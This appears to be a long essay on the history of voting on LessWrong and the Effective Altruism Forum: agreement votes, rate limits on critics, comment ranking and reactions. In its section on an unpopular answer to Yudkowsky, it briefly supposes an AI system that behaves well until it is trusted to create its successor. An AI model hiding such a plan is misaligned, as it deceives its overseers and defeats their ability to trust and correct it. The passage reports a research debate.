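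Another user in the 2023 discussion questioned why submissions to the Forum had to appear on LessWrong. LessWrong's moderators were considering firmer expectations of new users, and the user thought it odd to expect an interpretability researcher to have read the site's founding essays on rationality. A member of the team replied that the Forum was never meant to be the central place for all alignment discussion, and that almost everyone in the field had read those essays when it opened. The field had since grown much larger, and the team member somewhat wished it had another forum. The team member expected to rename the Alignment Forum, start a broader one or perhaps close the existing one within months.

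None of this had changed the admission rules by late 2026. In November, the FAQ on the Alignment Forum still described members as "heavily vetted", estimated that there were 50 to 100 of them, and warned that the group would not grow quickly. An independent board with representatives from major research organisations was supposed to oversee important decisions about the Forum, but administrators handled membership from day to day.

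The team does not appear to have published a newer count. Readers have complained about other outdated parts of the FAQ, including a reading list with nothing on interpretability, and a team member agreed that it needed updating. The rules for the queue are better documented. In August 2026, the Alignment Forum's *Note! This is how submissions work for non-members* still promised a decision within three days and at least one sentence explaining any rejection.

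Researchers who share Hase's preference for a journal now have one devoted to alignment. In April 2026, the founders of the Alignment Journal said that feedback on sites such as the Alignment Forum was very uneven, and that only the most popular work reliably got deep expert review. They planned to announce submitted papers publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review them. Editors would then choose reviewers from the volunteers by expertise. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that the journal was open for submissions.

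The journal offers critics who aren't Forum members a slower and less public way to be heard. Under the April plan, reviewers would have about four weeks to report, and their discussion with the authors would stay confidential. If the journal accepted a paper, readers would get a reviewer's summary of its strengths and weaknesses. A comment submitted to the Forum is normally public on LessWrong from the start, even if the administrators later reject it.

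## Trials of separate votes and the split of karma from agreement in 2022

The submission queue gave outsiders a new way onto the Alignment Forum but did not change voting on LessWrong. People had been asking for a separate agreement vote for years, though one user who liked the idea still expected it to be too complicated, like 90 percent of feature ideas.

The LessWrong team eventually spent a few weeks building alternative voting systems and tried them on live threads, where readers could complain about them while using them to vote.

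### Two votes on a painful thread

The team first tried separate votes on a post that discussed suicides and psychosis among named people. Each comment had the usual vote, for a reader's overall feeling about it, and a second vote for whether the reader agreed with it. Only the overall vote affected the sorting of comments and the commenter's karma.

One reader thought this was the wrong thread for an experiment and wanted the team to pick a less weighty subject. The team answered that it had asked the post's author first and had chosen the thread because discussions like this one tended to go badly under the usual system. That is a fair reason, since a second vote adds little on a quiet thread, where most people like what they agree with.

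Readers soon found uses for the agreement vote. When two people remembered the same events differently, one voter would upvote both for discussing it and leave agreement blank, having no inside information. Another user reported a display bug and was slightly hurt to see a "disagree" on the report, then realised that the voter probably just didn't have the same bug. Somebody else posted "Yudkowsky is so awesome!!" to see whether a comment could collect agreement and downvotes at once. A reply pointed out that the comment deserved upvotes as a useful demonstration, but that upvoting it would stop it from demonstrating anything.

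The two votes also confused some users. One expected the left-hand vote to be for agreement, but another warned that if the team swapped them, people would click "agree" by accident when they meant to vote as usual. A third had assumed that the agreement number counted people, and was unpleasantly surprised when one click on "agree" added two points. One participant noticed that a single agreement score is less informative for longer comments with more parts. The team released the feature without solving the last two problems, so users raised them again in June.

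### Four more scores and four emoji

On 3 January 2022 the team tried something much more elaborate. jimrandomh (2022), in *Open Thread*, kept the overall vote and added four others, each with a positive and a negative end:

| Label beside the comment | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | True | False |
| Aim | Hits the mark | Misses the point |
| Clarity | Clear | Muddled |
| Seeking | Seeks truth | Seeks conflict |

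Readers could also attach emoji for scepticism, enthusiasm, surprise and empathy. The four extra votes had the same weights as ordinary ones and could be normal or strong, but only the overall vote changed the author's karma.

jimrandomh wanted the ballot to shape the site's culture. Anyone who moved the mouse over the vote buttons would see what the team thought made a comment good or bad, even if they rarely voted. The two-vote trial had no such ambition, since "agree" and "disagree" don't tell anyone how to write.

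The comment that did best in the thread was a complaint about the system. Its author, Zach Stein-Perlman, was "closest to 'hate it'". He thought the extra scores made both voting and reading slower and told readers little that they couldn't learn from the comment itself. He also expected to write worse comments if he was always trying to make them look true, clear and well aimed. Another user replied that regulars might not need the scores but newcomers would, because most of their comments get few votes and fewer replies. Here is how readers scored those two comments and jimrandomh's explanation of the experiment:

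| Comment | Overall | Truth | Aim | Clarity | Seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein-Perlman's complaint | 47 | 4 | 12 | 19 | 8 |
| The case for helping newcomers | 20 | 2 | −6 | – | −9 |
| jimrandomh's explanation | 13 | – | 5 | 3 | 17 |

The middle row is hard to interpret. The comment is polite and constructive, and readers liked it overall, yet its score for seeking truth is −9. Some voters may have thought it was looking for a fight. Others may have clicked the wrong side, because the ballot put the virtues on the left and the vices on the right, the reverse of LessWrong's ordinary buttons. The dashes are also ambiguous. One participant complained that a score disappeared when opposing votes cancelled out, so readers couldn't tell divided opinion from no opinion.

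The user MondSemmel found the system distracting and overwhelming, and thought truth, aim, clarity and truth-seeking were too closely related to need separate votes. Another user didn't mind the overlap, since all four were meant to promote the same culture, but had trouble telling "hits the mark" from "true". One emoji appeared as a grey rectangle on some devices, and a user who received several hearts couldn't tell whether they meant empathy or love.

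MondSemmel guessed that a final system would have two or three scores, and the team settled on two. The January thread had tested whether voters would rate each comment on several qualities, and many of the people most interested in the site's voting system found that too much work.

### The release

On 24 June 2022, after trying the two-vote system on more than 15 threads, the team switched on agreement votes for all new comment threads. Ben Pace, who wrote the announcement, had the impression that the system had worked as hoped and helped people communicate about what was true. He offered no measurements, and one commenter asked what observations would count for or against it.

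Pace also gave personal reasons for wanting the split. *Add Agree/Disagree Voting*, a proposal to copy the feature on a debate forum called The Motte, quotes several of them. He could now upvote a comment he was unsure about without seeming to declare it true. He could also strongly agree with someone without helping that person gain status for repeating a common position at length. As an example, he said many people have valuable but incompatible ideas about how artificial general intelligence will develop, and he wanted all of them to get karma and readers for excellent work. At most one of several incompatible forecasts can be right, so rewarding only correct ones would require choosing among them before anyone knows which is right.

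The released version had these rules:

| | Karma vote | Agreement vote |
|---|---|---|
| Where readers can cast it | Posts and comments | Comments only |
| Choices | Strong down, down, none, up, strong up | Strong disagree, disagree, none, agree, strong agree |
| Weight | Rises with the voter's karma | Rises with the voter's karma |
| Effect on sorting and visibility | Yes | None |
| Effect on the author's karma | Yes | None |
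| Automatic vote on one's own new comment | Normal upvote | None |

The two votes on a comment are independent. Each has five states, including no vote, so there are 25 combinations.

Several users found it absurd that authors could still manually agree with their own comments. One suggested forbidding it, arguing that readers learn nothing from an author's strong agreement with their own comment, though they can at least infer from a strong self-upvote that the author thinks the comment is important. Another wanted the automatic karma and agreement votes to match, so that new comments wouldn't start out looking controversial. A comment by someone with 1,000 karma starts with a karma score of 2 and an agreement score of 0, and a newcomer could easily read the gap as a lack of agreement.

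After LessWrong added a separate agreement vote, the karma vote still asked for an overall judgement, and voters could still count agreement as part of it. Some users misunderstood this, including one who assumed that the karma vote was now supposed to leave agreement out and learned only later that it wasn't.

One critic of the change thought agreement should count in the ranking. This user's votes had roughly reflected how glad they were that someone had written a comment, multiplied by how much they agreed with it, and they thought the product was a good guide to what others should read. Someone replied that the most useful comment may be a surprising one when people are exploring a topic. When someone has asked a question, the reply continued, readers just want the right answer, but they will probably upvote it even without counting agreement. Another participant proposed a slider that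 would let a post's author decide how much agreement counted towards karma, but the team kept one rule for every thread.

### What +8 and −9 mean

Duncan Sabien, a LessWrong writer who had wanted some kind of two-part vote, disliked the one he got. He described seeing a comment with +8 for karma and −9 for agreement and having no idea whether people thought it was good but wrong, or whether one group had upvoted it and a different group had disagreed. He would have liked at least to see how many people had cast each kind of vote.

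Suppose the +8 came from four people, whose votes were worth +2, +2, +6 and −2. The −9 could have come about in many ways. Here are two, with the sum that LessWrong shows and the ratio of "agree" to "disagree" votes that GreaterWrong, the alternative interface, shows by default:

| Agreement votes | LessWrong's sum | GreaterWrong's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| −6, −2, −1 | −9 | 0:3 |
| Nine votes of −1 | −9 | 0:9 |

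In the first case, one strong vote accounts for two thirds of the disagreement. If that person had cast a normal vote, with a weight of 2, the score would have been −5. All three voters could also be among the four who voted on karma, and may well have thought the comment good but wrong. In the second case, nine people disagree, and at least five of them did not vote on karma. LessWrong's score is the same in both cases, although an author deciding whether to reconsider would probably treat them differently.

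GreaterWrong's ratio tells them apart because it counts voters, but it doesn't show how strongly they voted or how much karma they had. If five newcomers agree with a comment, for 1 point each, and a user with 25,000 karma strongly disagrees, for 10, LessWrong shows −5, which looks like rejection, while GreaterWrong shows 5:1, which looks like broad support. One user did see a comment in the launch discussion fall to −10 for agreement on a single vote, and called the result close to "laughably absurd".

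When GreaterWrong added the feature, it gave the example of a comment with a ratio of 10:1. Hovering over the ratio showed a total of 19. Ten agreeing votes of 2 points each and one disagreeing vote of 1 point would give that total, but so would many other combinations.

A commenter on the launch post argued for showing agreement votes as something like a ratio. A low karma total means much the same thing whether it comes from mixed votes or few votes, because either way readers haven't shown much net enthusiasm. But someone who casts no agreement vote hasn't disagreed, so the useful figure is how much those who voted agreed. The commenter suggested showing the total beside the number of votes, as in "20 / 12", or dividing one by the other.

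Showing only the total divided by the number of votes would be a mistake. In the example above, this gives −3 for the three voters and −1 for the nine, so the comment that more people dispute would look less disputed. Showing the total and the number of votes together avoids this, but Sabien still couldn't tell whether the people who upvoted his comment were the same ones who disagreed with it. Someone had foreseen that problem when the idea was still under discussion and suggested special labels for "upvoted but disagree" and "downvoted but agree".

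The case for weighting votes is much stronger for karma votes, which decide what other people see, than for agreement votes, which don't move a comment up or down and exist only to inform. Weighting agreement votes lets readers give more credit to the opinions of established users, but a person can earn 25,000 karma by writing about psychology and still know little about the machine learning result under discussion.

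### "Agree" or "true"

Users had already argued about the labels in January, when the ballot offered "true" and "false". One participant preferred "agree" and "disagree" because a vote depends on the reader as well as the comment, and "false" implies that the reader knows better. Another found it unpleasant to mark an honest statement of someone's feelings as false. A third disagreed, saying that agreement was "not a relevant axis of quality" on LessWrong. This user argued that readers should check any claims a comment makes about reality, and that a quick poll on whose experiences match is a different tool.

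In June the team chose "agree" and "disagree", and Sabien objected. He had hoped for a vote that would train people to separate what is true from what they would like to see more of. He expected people to use "disagree" to show that the writer was not part of their group, and said that the negative numbers already made him want to stay away from the site.

Some users saw little difference between "agree" and "true". One said that, as far as he could tell, he took "agree" to mean that the comment was true, and he wouldn't mind if the team changed the label. Another preferred "agree" because approving and agreeing are things a voter does, while truth is a property of the comment. This user proposed keeping the label but adding hover text explaining that the vote is about whether the comment's content is true.

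In a more careful reply, someone pointed out that the two labels differ in meaning when a statement refers to the speaker. A reader who disagrees with "I see a parrot" may only mean that they don't see one themselves, while a reader who calls it false means that the speaker doesn't see one. For "There are parrots in the world", agreeing means the same as calling it true.

Sabien's complaint, like the bug report in the first trial, was a statement about the speaker. One commenter said it would be natural to upvote the complaint so that the team noticed the problem, and to click "disagree" to say "I don't feel this way" without accusing him of lying about his feelings. Sabien replied that he could work this out with effort, but that people wouldn't find the numbers easier to read just because they ought to. He said he had been seeing the numbers for months, so his objection didn't come from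 a lack of experience with them.

"Agree" therefore suits reports of personal experience, and "true" suits factual claims, which make up most criticism of research. If a critic writes that an experiment's test questions were also in its training data, readers need to know whether someone has checked, but an agreement score of +12 could come entirely from people who find the criticism plausible. A "true" button might have made a few of them hesitate before clicking, though many would no doubt have used it to mean "agree" anyway. One supporter of clearer labels admitted this, but found people ignoring an explicit instruction easier to tolerate than a button that seemed to mean about six different things.

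### One click or two

Sabien also wanted readers to cast both votes at once, using a single four-way button with good and bad on the vertical axis and true and false on the horizontal one. Clicking one of its four parts would register a combined vote such as "good and false", and holding the button down would make the vote a strong one. He predicted that with two separate votes, most people would use the first and largely ignore the second.

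A commenter who had used the new system for a couple of days agreed that one click would be more convenient than moving the mouse between two sets of buttons, but counted nine possible responses with Sabien's button, compared with 25 in LessWrong's system. Sabien's button has four directions at two strengths, plus the option of not voting (4 × 2 + 1 = 9).

In eight of the 16 missing states, the reader votes on both questions but at different strengths, for example with a strong upvote and a mild disagreement. Few people would miss those. The other eight, in which the reader answers only one question, are much more important. One user wanted to thank an expert for explaining an unfamiliar subject without pretending to know whether the explanation was correct. Under Sabien's design, that reader would have to guess or not vote. Another user objected that people would have to reward or punish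 a writer whenever they marked a claim true or false, and expected this to bring popular opinions even more karma.

Someone suggested keeping the single click by drawing a second diamond around the first and making every corner and region clickable, which would allow all 25 responses. They conceded that this would be somewhat hard to explain, but thought experienced users could learn it.

At the launch, users' opinions on whether people would ignore the second vote varied with their own habits. One user felt "zero motivation" to use it and another planned to click only the first button, while a third predicted that people would use agreement votes a great deal, forever. During the two-vote trial, one participant had cast many more agreement votes than overall votes, and another had done the reverse.

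### Comments that make several claims

Neither "agree" nor "true" works well when a comment makes more than one claim, and the launch rules didn't specify how to vote on such comments. Suppose a critic claims that some of an alignment experiment's test questions were in the training data, that this explains the result, and that the author should withdraw the post. Three readers each accept two of these claims, and each rejects a different one. If each vote is worth 1 point, the score is −3 when readers click "disagree" on any comment containing a claim they reject, and +3 when they go by the majority of the claims, although two of the three readers accept each claim in both cases.

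One user posted a comment and then repeated each of its claims in a separate reply, so that people could vote on them individually. This requires no new software, but it clutters the thread and depends on the writer to separate the claims. On the Effective Altruism Forum, another user argued that people should make a habit of splitting long comments into several short ones, but admitted that this would look strange at first.

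Another proposal was to let a post's author name one central claim for readers to vote on. One commenter replied that this could mislead, and gave the example of a long post Yudkowsky had recently published on why advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. If he had picked the claim that the risk of extinction is at least 50 percent, many readers might have agreed, and the post would have appeared to have their support. But the post also makes many claims that are more specific and more pessimistic, and some of those readers would reject them. The commenter preferred to let an author mark several claims and have readers vote on each, with no total for the post.

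The same difficulty is a good reason to leave posts out of agreement voting, since most posts make far more claims than a comment does. Some users still wanted agreement votes on posts, to distinguish critical posts that people both appreciate and agree with from those they only appreciate. The Effective Altruism Forum's developers liked the idea and said they had started with comments mainly because that was technically much easier.

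Perhaps the most ambitious suggestion at the launch was to let readers highlight part of a comment and mark how likely they thought it was to be true. In 2023, LessWrong introduced inline reactions, a similar but simpler feature.

### Changes since 2022

The Effective Altruism Forum adopted agreement votes about two months after LessWrong. It had planned a longer test in which authors could switch them on for their own posts, but the test went so slowly that the developers felt they were wasting a good tool. In 2023 the forum combined agreement votes with a new set of reactions and removed strong agreement and disagreement. When LessWrong tested reactions that year, one user asked for them to replace agreement votes, but LessWrong kept both.

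LessWrong's basic design has lasted, and the main later dispute is about where to put the scores. In *LessWrong Shows You Social Signals Before the Comment*, the user TurnTrout complained that people see the author's name, karma and agreement score before they read the comment. TurnTrout wanted LessWrong to hide both scores for the first hour and then show them below the comment. The post also lists browser filters that hide the scores, including agreement scores on the Alignment Forum.

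Habryka replied that he reads perhaps a tenth of what he scrolls past and needs the karma score to choose what to read. This is a good argument for keeping karma at the top of a comment, but not for keeping agreement there, since a reader can decide whether a comment is worth reading without knowing how many people share its conclusion. TurnTrout came to favor a similar layout, with karma above the comment and the full set of scores and buttons below.

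The team has moved both scores to the bottom of comments in LessWrong's front-page feed, where it shortens comments so that the end is always nearby. Habryka was reluctant to move only the agreement score to the bottom in ordinary threads. It would take up more space, and he thought users learned from seeing the two numbers side by side that LessWrong separates approval from agreement, which he called "a really important cultural touchstone".

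## Whether the agreement vote protects unpopular critics

Supporters of the agreement vote hoped it would make LessWrong easier on people with unpopular views. Readers who thought a comment was wrong would click "disagree" instead of downvoting it. The comment would stay near the top of the thread, and its author would keep their karma and carry on writing. When users of the Effective Altruism Forum discussed copying the feature, one said they were tired of getting downvotes for useful information that supported an unpopular conclusion.

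Any protection for unpopular critics depends on how readers use the karma vote. They can click "disagree" and also downvote, and a comment that nobody downvotes still needs upvotes to rise.

### An unpopular answer to Yudkowsky

In February 2025, the user joshc published *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, a post about handing alignment research over to AI systems. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, Yudkowsky asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI to report good ones.

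joshc answered with a scheme that starts with AI systems imitating Yudkowsky on short tasks. The imitations would build successors able to work for longer, and a varied group of them would look for faults in one another. One might plan to behave well until it had the job of creating its successor, but joshc thought researchers could learn to detect such plans.

Two other people challenged Yudkowsky in the same discussion. Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher, objected to his criticism of a forecast by the funder Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky had described the forecast as "AGI in 2050", but Shlegeris pointed out that it gave a 15 percent chance of artificial general intelligence before 2036. The user Noosphere89 argued that neural networks are too messy for anyone to prove that a plan like joshc's must fail. Here are the scores:

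| Comment | Karma | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| joshc's answer | 37 | −24 |
| Shlegeris's objection | 34 | 15 |
| Noosphere89's argument | 1 | Not listed |

joshc was defending a post rather than criticising one, but was still on the unpopular side of an argument with LessWrong's founder. The answer kept a high score although most of the agreement votes went against it. If the people who disagreed had taken the same 24 points off its karma, it would have had 13. joshc then replied to Yudkowsky three more times, and each reply had at least 10 karma and a slightly positive agreement score. This is what the feature's supporters had hoped for, though an author has good reasons to keep defending a post whatever the votes.

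Noosphere89's argument did much worse. Its score of 1 equaled its author's automatic upvote. Yudkowsky still replied, saying he wasn't claiming that the plan broke a law of nature and wanted to know what the plan was. But in the thread's usual order, the argument would have appeared well below joshc's answer, and it would have stayed there until someone upvoted it, even if every reader who disagreed had left its karma alone.

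### Two scores that usually move together

When LessWrong launched the agreement vote, one user offered to bet that karma would follow agreement in most cases. The user expected exceptions, including true but banal comments, threads with a lot of social conflict, and excellent arguments for conclusions that readers reject. Even if the user was right, the agreement vote could still protect the unpopular critics who most need it, because the last exception covers those with excellent arguments.

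The Effective Altruism Forum switched on agreement votes in September 2022 and promised to review the decision in October. *Overall karma vs agreement karma* plotted the two scores for comments from the forum's first months with the feature and found a "strong relationship" between them, but did not give a correlation coefficient.

People in the discussion suggested three explanations. Voters may be biased and overrate comments they agree with. They may also be good judges, in which case true comments tend to earn both agreement and karma. Or some comments may have more readers, and so collect more votes of both kinds. The person who suggested this last explanation expected it to be the most important.

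An invented example shows how much difference the number of readers can make. Suppose four comments appear in a quiet thread and four in a busy one, where everything gets ten times as many votes:

| Comment | Quiet thread: karma | Quiet thread: agreement | Busy thread: karma | Busy thread: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 20 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 40 | 10 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 40 | 30 |

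Within each thread, the correlation between karma and agreement is exactly zero, but across all eight comments it is about 0.69. The forum's chart could therefore look much the same whether or not disagreement lowers critics' karma. A better test would compare comments in the same thread, or check how often people who click "disagree" also downvote. Only the sites' administrators could run the second test, because individual votes are private.

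In the Effective Altruism Forum's launch discussion, one user said they could not imagine strongly disagreeing with something but wanting more people to see it. Another replied that this comment was a good example, since they had upvoted it and clicked "disagree". The first user still expected to cast both votes the same way in the vast majority of cases, and to strongly downvote any idea that seemed outright dangerous.

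The agreement vote gives little protection to a critic whose view strikes many readers as dangerous. A commenter on *The perils of popularity* thought separate votes help a little, but not enough on bitter topics where many voters have a stake in the outcome. The commenter compared these voters to judges, who are supposed to withdraw from such cases.

The Effective Altruism Forum's most agreed-with comments that year also give critics some reason to worry. According to one reader of *Overall karma vs agreement karma*, they all defended someone, mostly the movement's leaders, against questioning or criticism.

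### How downvotes can restrict a critic

Since 2023, low karma on LessWrong has affected how often people can comment as well as where their comments appear on the page. To cope with a growing number of users that year, a member of the LessWrong team suggested in *LW team is adjusting moderation policy* a default limit of one comment a day and one post a week, with more allowed for people whose contributions earned upvotes. The team later built automatic rate limits for people whose recent contributions had scored badly. In *LW account restricted*, the team called its early limits partly "an experiment" and admitted that it could not yet limit someone's posts without also limiting their comments.

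Agreement votes do not count towards these limits. Suppose, to simplify, that the software adds up the scores of a person's last 20 comments and limits anyone whose total is negative. A critic has written 19 comments that each scored 2, followed by one that readers strongly reject:

| | Readers downvote it | Readers only click "disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| 19 earlier comments | 38 | 38 |
| The unpopular comment | −41 | 1 |
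| **Total** | **−3** | **39** |
| **Result** | Limited | No limit |

If the critic's new comments also score 2 each, the total stays at −3 until the unpopular comment drops out of the last 20, which takes 20 days at one comment a day. If the same readers only click "disagree", the critic can reply to all of them the same afternoon.

In *What's with all the bans recently*, Gerald Monroe (2024) looked through the profiles of people LessWrong had restricted and concluded that one of them had probably been restricted because of a single comment that scored −41. Monroe also noticed that many of the others never wrote the 20 further comments they needed to escape the effect of one bad score.

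The real rules are more complicated and have changed. A participant in *Rate limiting as a mod tool* worried that anyone could search for users with little recent karma and strongly downvote them until they could no longer use the site. Someone later reported hitting a limit because of a few strong downvotes on one comment and new downvotes on older comments that still had positive scores. The team responded by applying limits only when enough different people had downvoted comments with negative totals. That makes it much harder for one hostile voter to silence someone, but does not help a critic whom many people downvote.

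### When the critic writes a post

The agreement vote can't protect people from downvotes on their posts, because readers can use it only on comments. In *The commenting restrictions on LessWrong seem bad* (2023), omnizoid complained of being limited to one comment every few days after publishing several controversial posts, including one that said Yudkowsky was often badly wrong. The limit stopped omnizoid from answering objections even under posts that had done well.

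Raemon, a member of the site's team, agreed with part of the complaint. Two of the eight rules that limited comments had also applied to people's own posts. Raemon changed both, so that the only limit on authors replying under their own posts was the 8-second wait between comments that applied to everyone. But Raemon still thought omnizoid deserved a limit for arguing poorly, and in an inflammatory way, about a topic the site had covered many times.

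John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, was fairly sure that readers would have downvoted omnizoid's posts heavily even with a separate agreement vote, because the posts repeated arguments that most long-time users had dismissed years earlier. Another user thought it was obvious that people had downvoted the post about Yudkowsky for attacking him. A third suggested that users would have ignored a similar post about Jesus, while the Yudkowsky post attracted many readers and then disappointed them.

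An agreement vote on posts would have helped settle this. If readers had been able to click "disagree" and many had still downvoted, Wentworth's explanation would look stronger. With only one score, nobody could tell how much of the downvoting came from readers who thought omnizoid was wrong and how much from readers who thought the posts were bad. The limit on omnizoid's comments treated both groups' votes the same way.

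Participants in that discussion also argued about whether LessWrong needs rate limits at all. One wrote that if voters can tell which arguments are worth having, moderators have less reason to prevent the others, though they might still move them down the page. The reply was that people mostly can tell, but find it hard to stay out of unproductive arguments. This is a reasonable case for limiting someone who keeps starting the same argument, but not for limiting someone over a single unpopular comment.

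### Moderators and the wave of limits in 2024

By 2024, moderators were also reviewing people by hand. They were testing a rule that flagged anyone with about five downvotes from users with more than 1,000 karma, on comments whose totals were already negative. They restricted 60 percent of the people it flagged. One moderator did not think the rule had "an amazing track record so far".

Monroe expected to find that the moderators were restricting people for their views on AI, but concluded that those views did not explain the pattern, since many of those on the list shared the pessimism about AI that is common on LessWrong. This is useful evidence because Monroe was among those restricted and so had a motive to find bias. But an informal review of about twenty profiles can't show whether voters or moderators are quicker to punish poor arguments when they support unpopular views.

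Habryka said he tried hard to avoid building an echo chamber and held himself to a higher standard before restricting people who disagreed with him. He was comfortable judging how people reasoned, but did not think he had a mandate to enforce his own conclusions. Readers are supposed to make a similar distinction when they use LessWrong's separate karma and agreement votes. If they use karma to downvote a critic's conclusion, they can trigger a moderator review, and the critic then depends on the moderators to notice the reason for the downvotes.

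The Effective Altruism Forum adopted LessWrong's automatic limits in 2025. Sarah Cheng, who leads the forum, explained in *All of Sarah Cheng's Comments + Replies* that they affect people who have low karma or whose recent contributions many others have downvoted. She hoped they would help with a growing number of poor AI-generated posts. A user named Jason feared that a committed group could use strong downvotes to silence its opponents, so he wanted a limit to apply only when about two thirds of the votes were negative. For example, if four people upvoted a comment for 1 point each and one strongly downvoted it for 9, its score would be −5, but the author would not be limited under Jason's rule because only a fifth of the votes would be negative. Cheng promised to consider his suggestions once the forum had more data.

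A newcomer to that forum had to wait five days between posts, mostly because readers had downvoted one comment about the irony of debating rights for AI while people still dispute basic human rights. Nobody had explained the downvotes. The forum already let readers disagree without taking karma away, but the newcomer got the impression that dissent wasn't welcome.

### Ranking comments by agreement

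One user of the Effective Altruism Forum proposed a compromise for readers who want agreement to affect the ranking, with agreement votes acting as a weak multiplier on karma. A comment with 100 karma and 100 agreement votes would get a weight of 100 × log₁₀(100), or 200, while one with 100 karma and no agreement votes would stay at 100.

The popular comment would count twice as much as the other, even though readers would have valued the two equally. The person who made the proposal suspected that people would respond by using the karma vote even more to express their opinions. At LessWrong's launch, another user had warned that a thread becomes an echo chamber more easily if it rewards the audience's main beliefs than if it rewards good arguments, including those for positions most people reject.

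Another user wanted to find good arguments they hadn't met before, and suggested letting readers search for comments that people appreciate but disagree with. The software would multiply a comment's karma by its agreement score and reverse the sign. joshc's answer to Yudkowsky, with 37 karma and −24 agreement, would score 888, and Shlegeris's objection would score −510. The search would need to exclude comments with negative karma, since a downvoted comment that many people agree with would also score well.

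In 2023, LessWrong users discussed borrowing from Community Notes, the system that Twitter uses to decide which notes to show under misleading posts. It looks for notes that appeal to people who usually disagree. Applied to comments, its model would predict each reader's rating like this:

rating = general mood + reader's friendliness + comment's helpfulness + (reader's polarity × comment's polarity)

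Friendliness is a reader's tendency to give high ratings. Polarity is the side of the main dispute that a reader or comment is on, which the software infers from the ratings. Helpfulness is the part of a comment's appeal that remains after accounting for these two, and it doesn't depend on the reader's side.

Take a site with nine readers on one side, with a polarity of 1, and one on the other, with a polarity of −1. Set general mood and friendliness to zero, and let ratings run from −1 to 1:

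| Comment | Rating from each of the nine | Rating from the one | Sum of ratings | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority's favourite | 1 | −1 | 8 | 0 |
| Fair criticism that both sides value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Minority's favourite | −1 | 1 | −8 | 0 |

Adding up the ratings puts the majority's favourite first and the minority's favourite far behind. If comments are ranked by helpfulness instead, the fair criticism comes first and the two favourites tie. Ranking by helpfulness would protect unpopular critics much better than an agreement vote does, because it still works when people downvote whatever they disagree with. But alignment researchers disagree about many things at once, and a model that accounts for only one dispute could easily treat a rare technical objection as noise. One participant suggested using agreement votes to identify the groups, which would let those votes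 influence the ranking somewhat without rewarding the majority's opinion.

Neither forum's recent changes point in this direction. The Effective Altruism Forum used the same code as LessWrong for years but began moving to its own new codebase in June 2026. *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026) announced no change to agreement votes, and a user listed them among the forum's unusual features when someone asked why it didn't use ordinary software. The move briefly affected which comments people saw. One user found that the new site always sorted comments by "New & upvoted", even though they had chosen a different order, and Etherington fixed the problem the same day.

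### Whether critics keep writing

A critic can keep their karma and still find the agreement score discouraging. Sabien, who disliked the two-vote system from the start, said negative agreement put him off commenting in a way that downvotes did not. Another LessWrong user felt bad when people downvoted and disagreed with a comment, but happy when they upvoted and disagreed with it. A third said high karma with low agreement would feel great, because it would mean they were adding a perspective the community valued.

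These writers might respond differently to joshc's 37 and −24, so the second score probably encourages some critics and drives others away. Adding up a person's agreement scores across all their comments would be worse. LessWrong doesn't do this, and one user warned at the launch that it would reward people for saying nothing controversial.

On LessWrong, a few strong votes could account for all of joshc's −24. Cheng explained that the Effective Altruism Forum counts users instead, so 24 disagreements there mean that 24 people disagreed. A critic there may see more people disagreeing with them, but at least knows that one or two senior users didn't produce the whole number.

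A commenter on Monroe's post said they had stopped taking part in LessWrong because of a rate limit, although they had been writing in good faith and just didn't fully agree with the site's prevailing views. Another restricted user found it "a little pathetic" that a comment could fall to −15 without anyone pointing out a mistake in it. An agreement score of −15 wouldn't have identified a mistake either, but it would have left the user free to ask why people disagreed. Other restricted users kept commenting, such as Noosphere89, who was on Monroe's list in 2024 because of a heavily downvoted comment about AI and was back arguing with Yudkowsky the following February.

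High karma doesn't guarantee that a critic will stay either. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, was one of the Effective Altruism Forum's most successful writers and had plenty of karma. In 2025, just after Cheng told her that she was criticising another user too personally, she replied that everything she had written since taking up the cause had met with "snobby discouragement". She said she would keep her account for new posts but stop commenting, and her reason was what people wrote to her.

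## Reactions to comments and to specific claims from 2023

Reactions let readers quickly give more specific feedback than a score allows. A reaction is a labelled icon, such as "Missed the point" or "Changed My Mind", that a reader attaches to a comment under their own name. The LessWrong team introduced reactions in May 2023. In early June it began testing inline reactions, which readers attach to a phrase or sentence within a comment.

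### The earlier proposal

A member of the team had argued for reactions earlier and compared three ways of doing it. Facebook offers a few reactions that everybody understands. Discord, a chat service, offers an almost unlimited number, and a few become customary. Slashdot, a technology news site, lets users pick a reason for their vote right after voting. The team member liked Discord's approach best.

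The proposer thought people will always want to cheer for their own side, so the most satisfying button on the page should neither move a comment up nor add to its author's karma. Buttons with more influence should take more effort to use. The proposer also wanted an easy way to explain a downvote. If the site required written explanations, many voters would probably stop giving feedback, partly because anyone who writes out a criticism may then have to defend it.

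The proposer saw that critical reactions would be harder to design than Facebook's reactions, because "love" and "sad" are simple ideas while useful criticism is often subtle. For example, a button labelled "Oversimplified" would lose the nuance of a complaint that a comment had probably glossed over a small error.

Votes on LessWrong are anonymous, but the proposer leaned towards showing the names of people who reacted. When several people develop a complicated idea together, it helps to know who accepts which part. The risk was that people would publicly like one another's comments to build alliances.

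One commenter warned that anonymous criticism through an icon could be worse than an anonymous downvote. An author can dismiss a downvote as the work of a troll, but an icon meaning "unclear" leaves the author wondering which point was unclear and whom to ask. Someone replied that readers could perhaps highlight part of a comment and react only to that part, as inline reactions later allowed.

The January 2022 voting trial also included four emoji, but they did not solve this problem. In *Open Thread Jan 2022 Vote Experiment*, Stein-Perlman's complaint about the new voting system received six scepticism emoji, four hearts and two surprise emoji. The six sceptics may have doubted his complaint or shared his doubts about the system.

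### From one thread to all new posts

In May 2023, the team opened a thread in which readers could react to whole comments. The developer who introduced it thought LessWrong made people's writing look less popular than it was, because readers who like a comment mostly upvote it without replying, while those who dislike it are more likely to reply. Most of the written replies an author gets are therefore negative. In the developer's view, Facebook uses reactions to push people towards good feelings. LessWrong's reactions were meant to convey specific praise and criticism, and to show newcomers what the site values.

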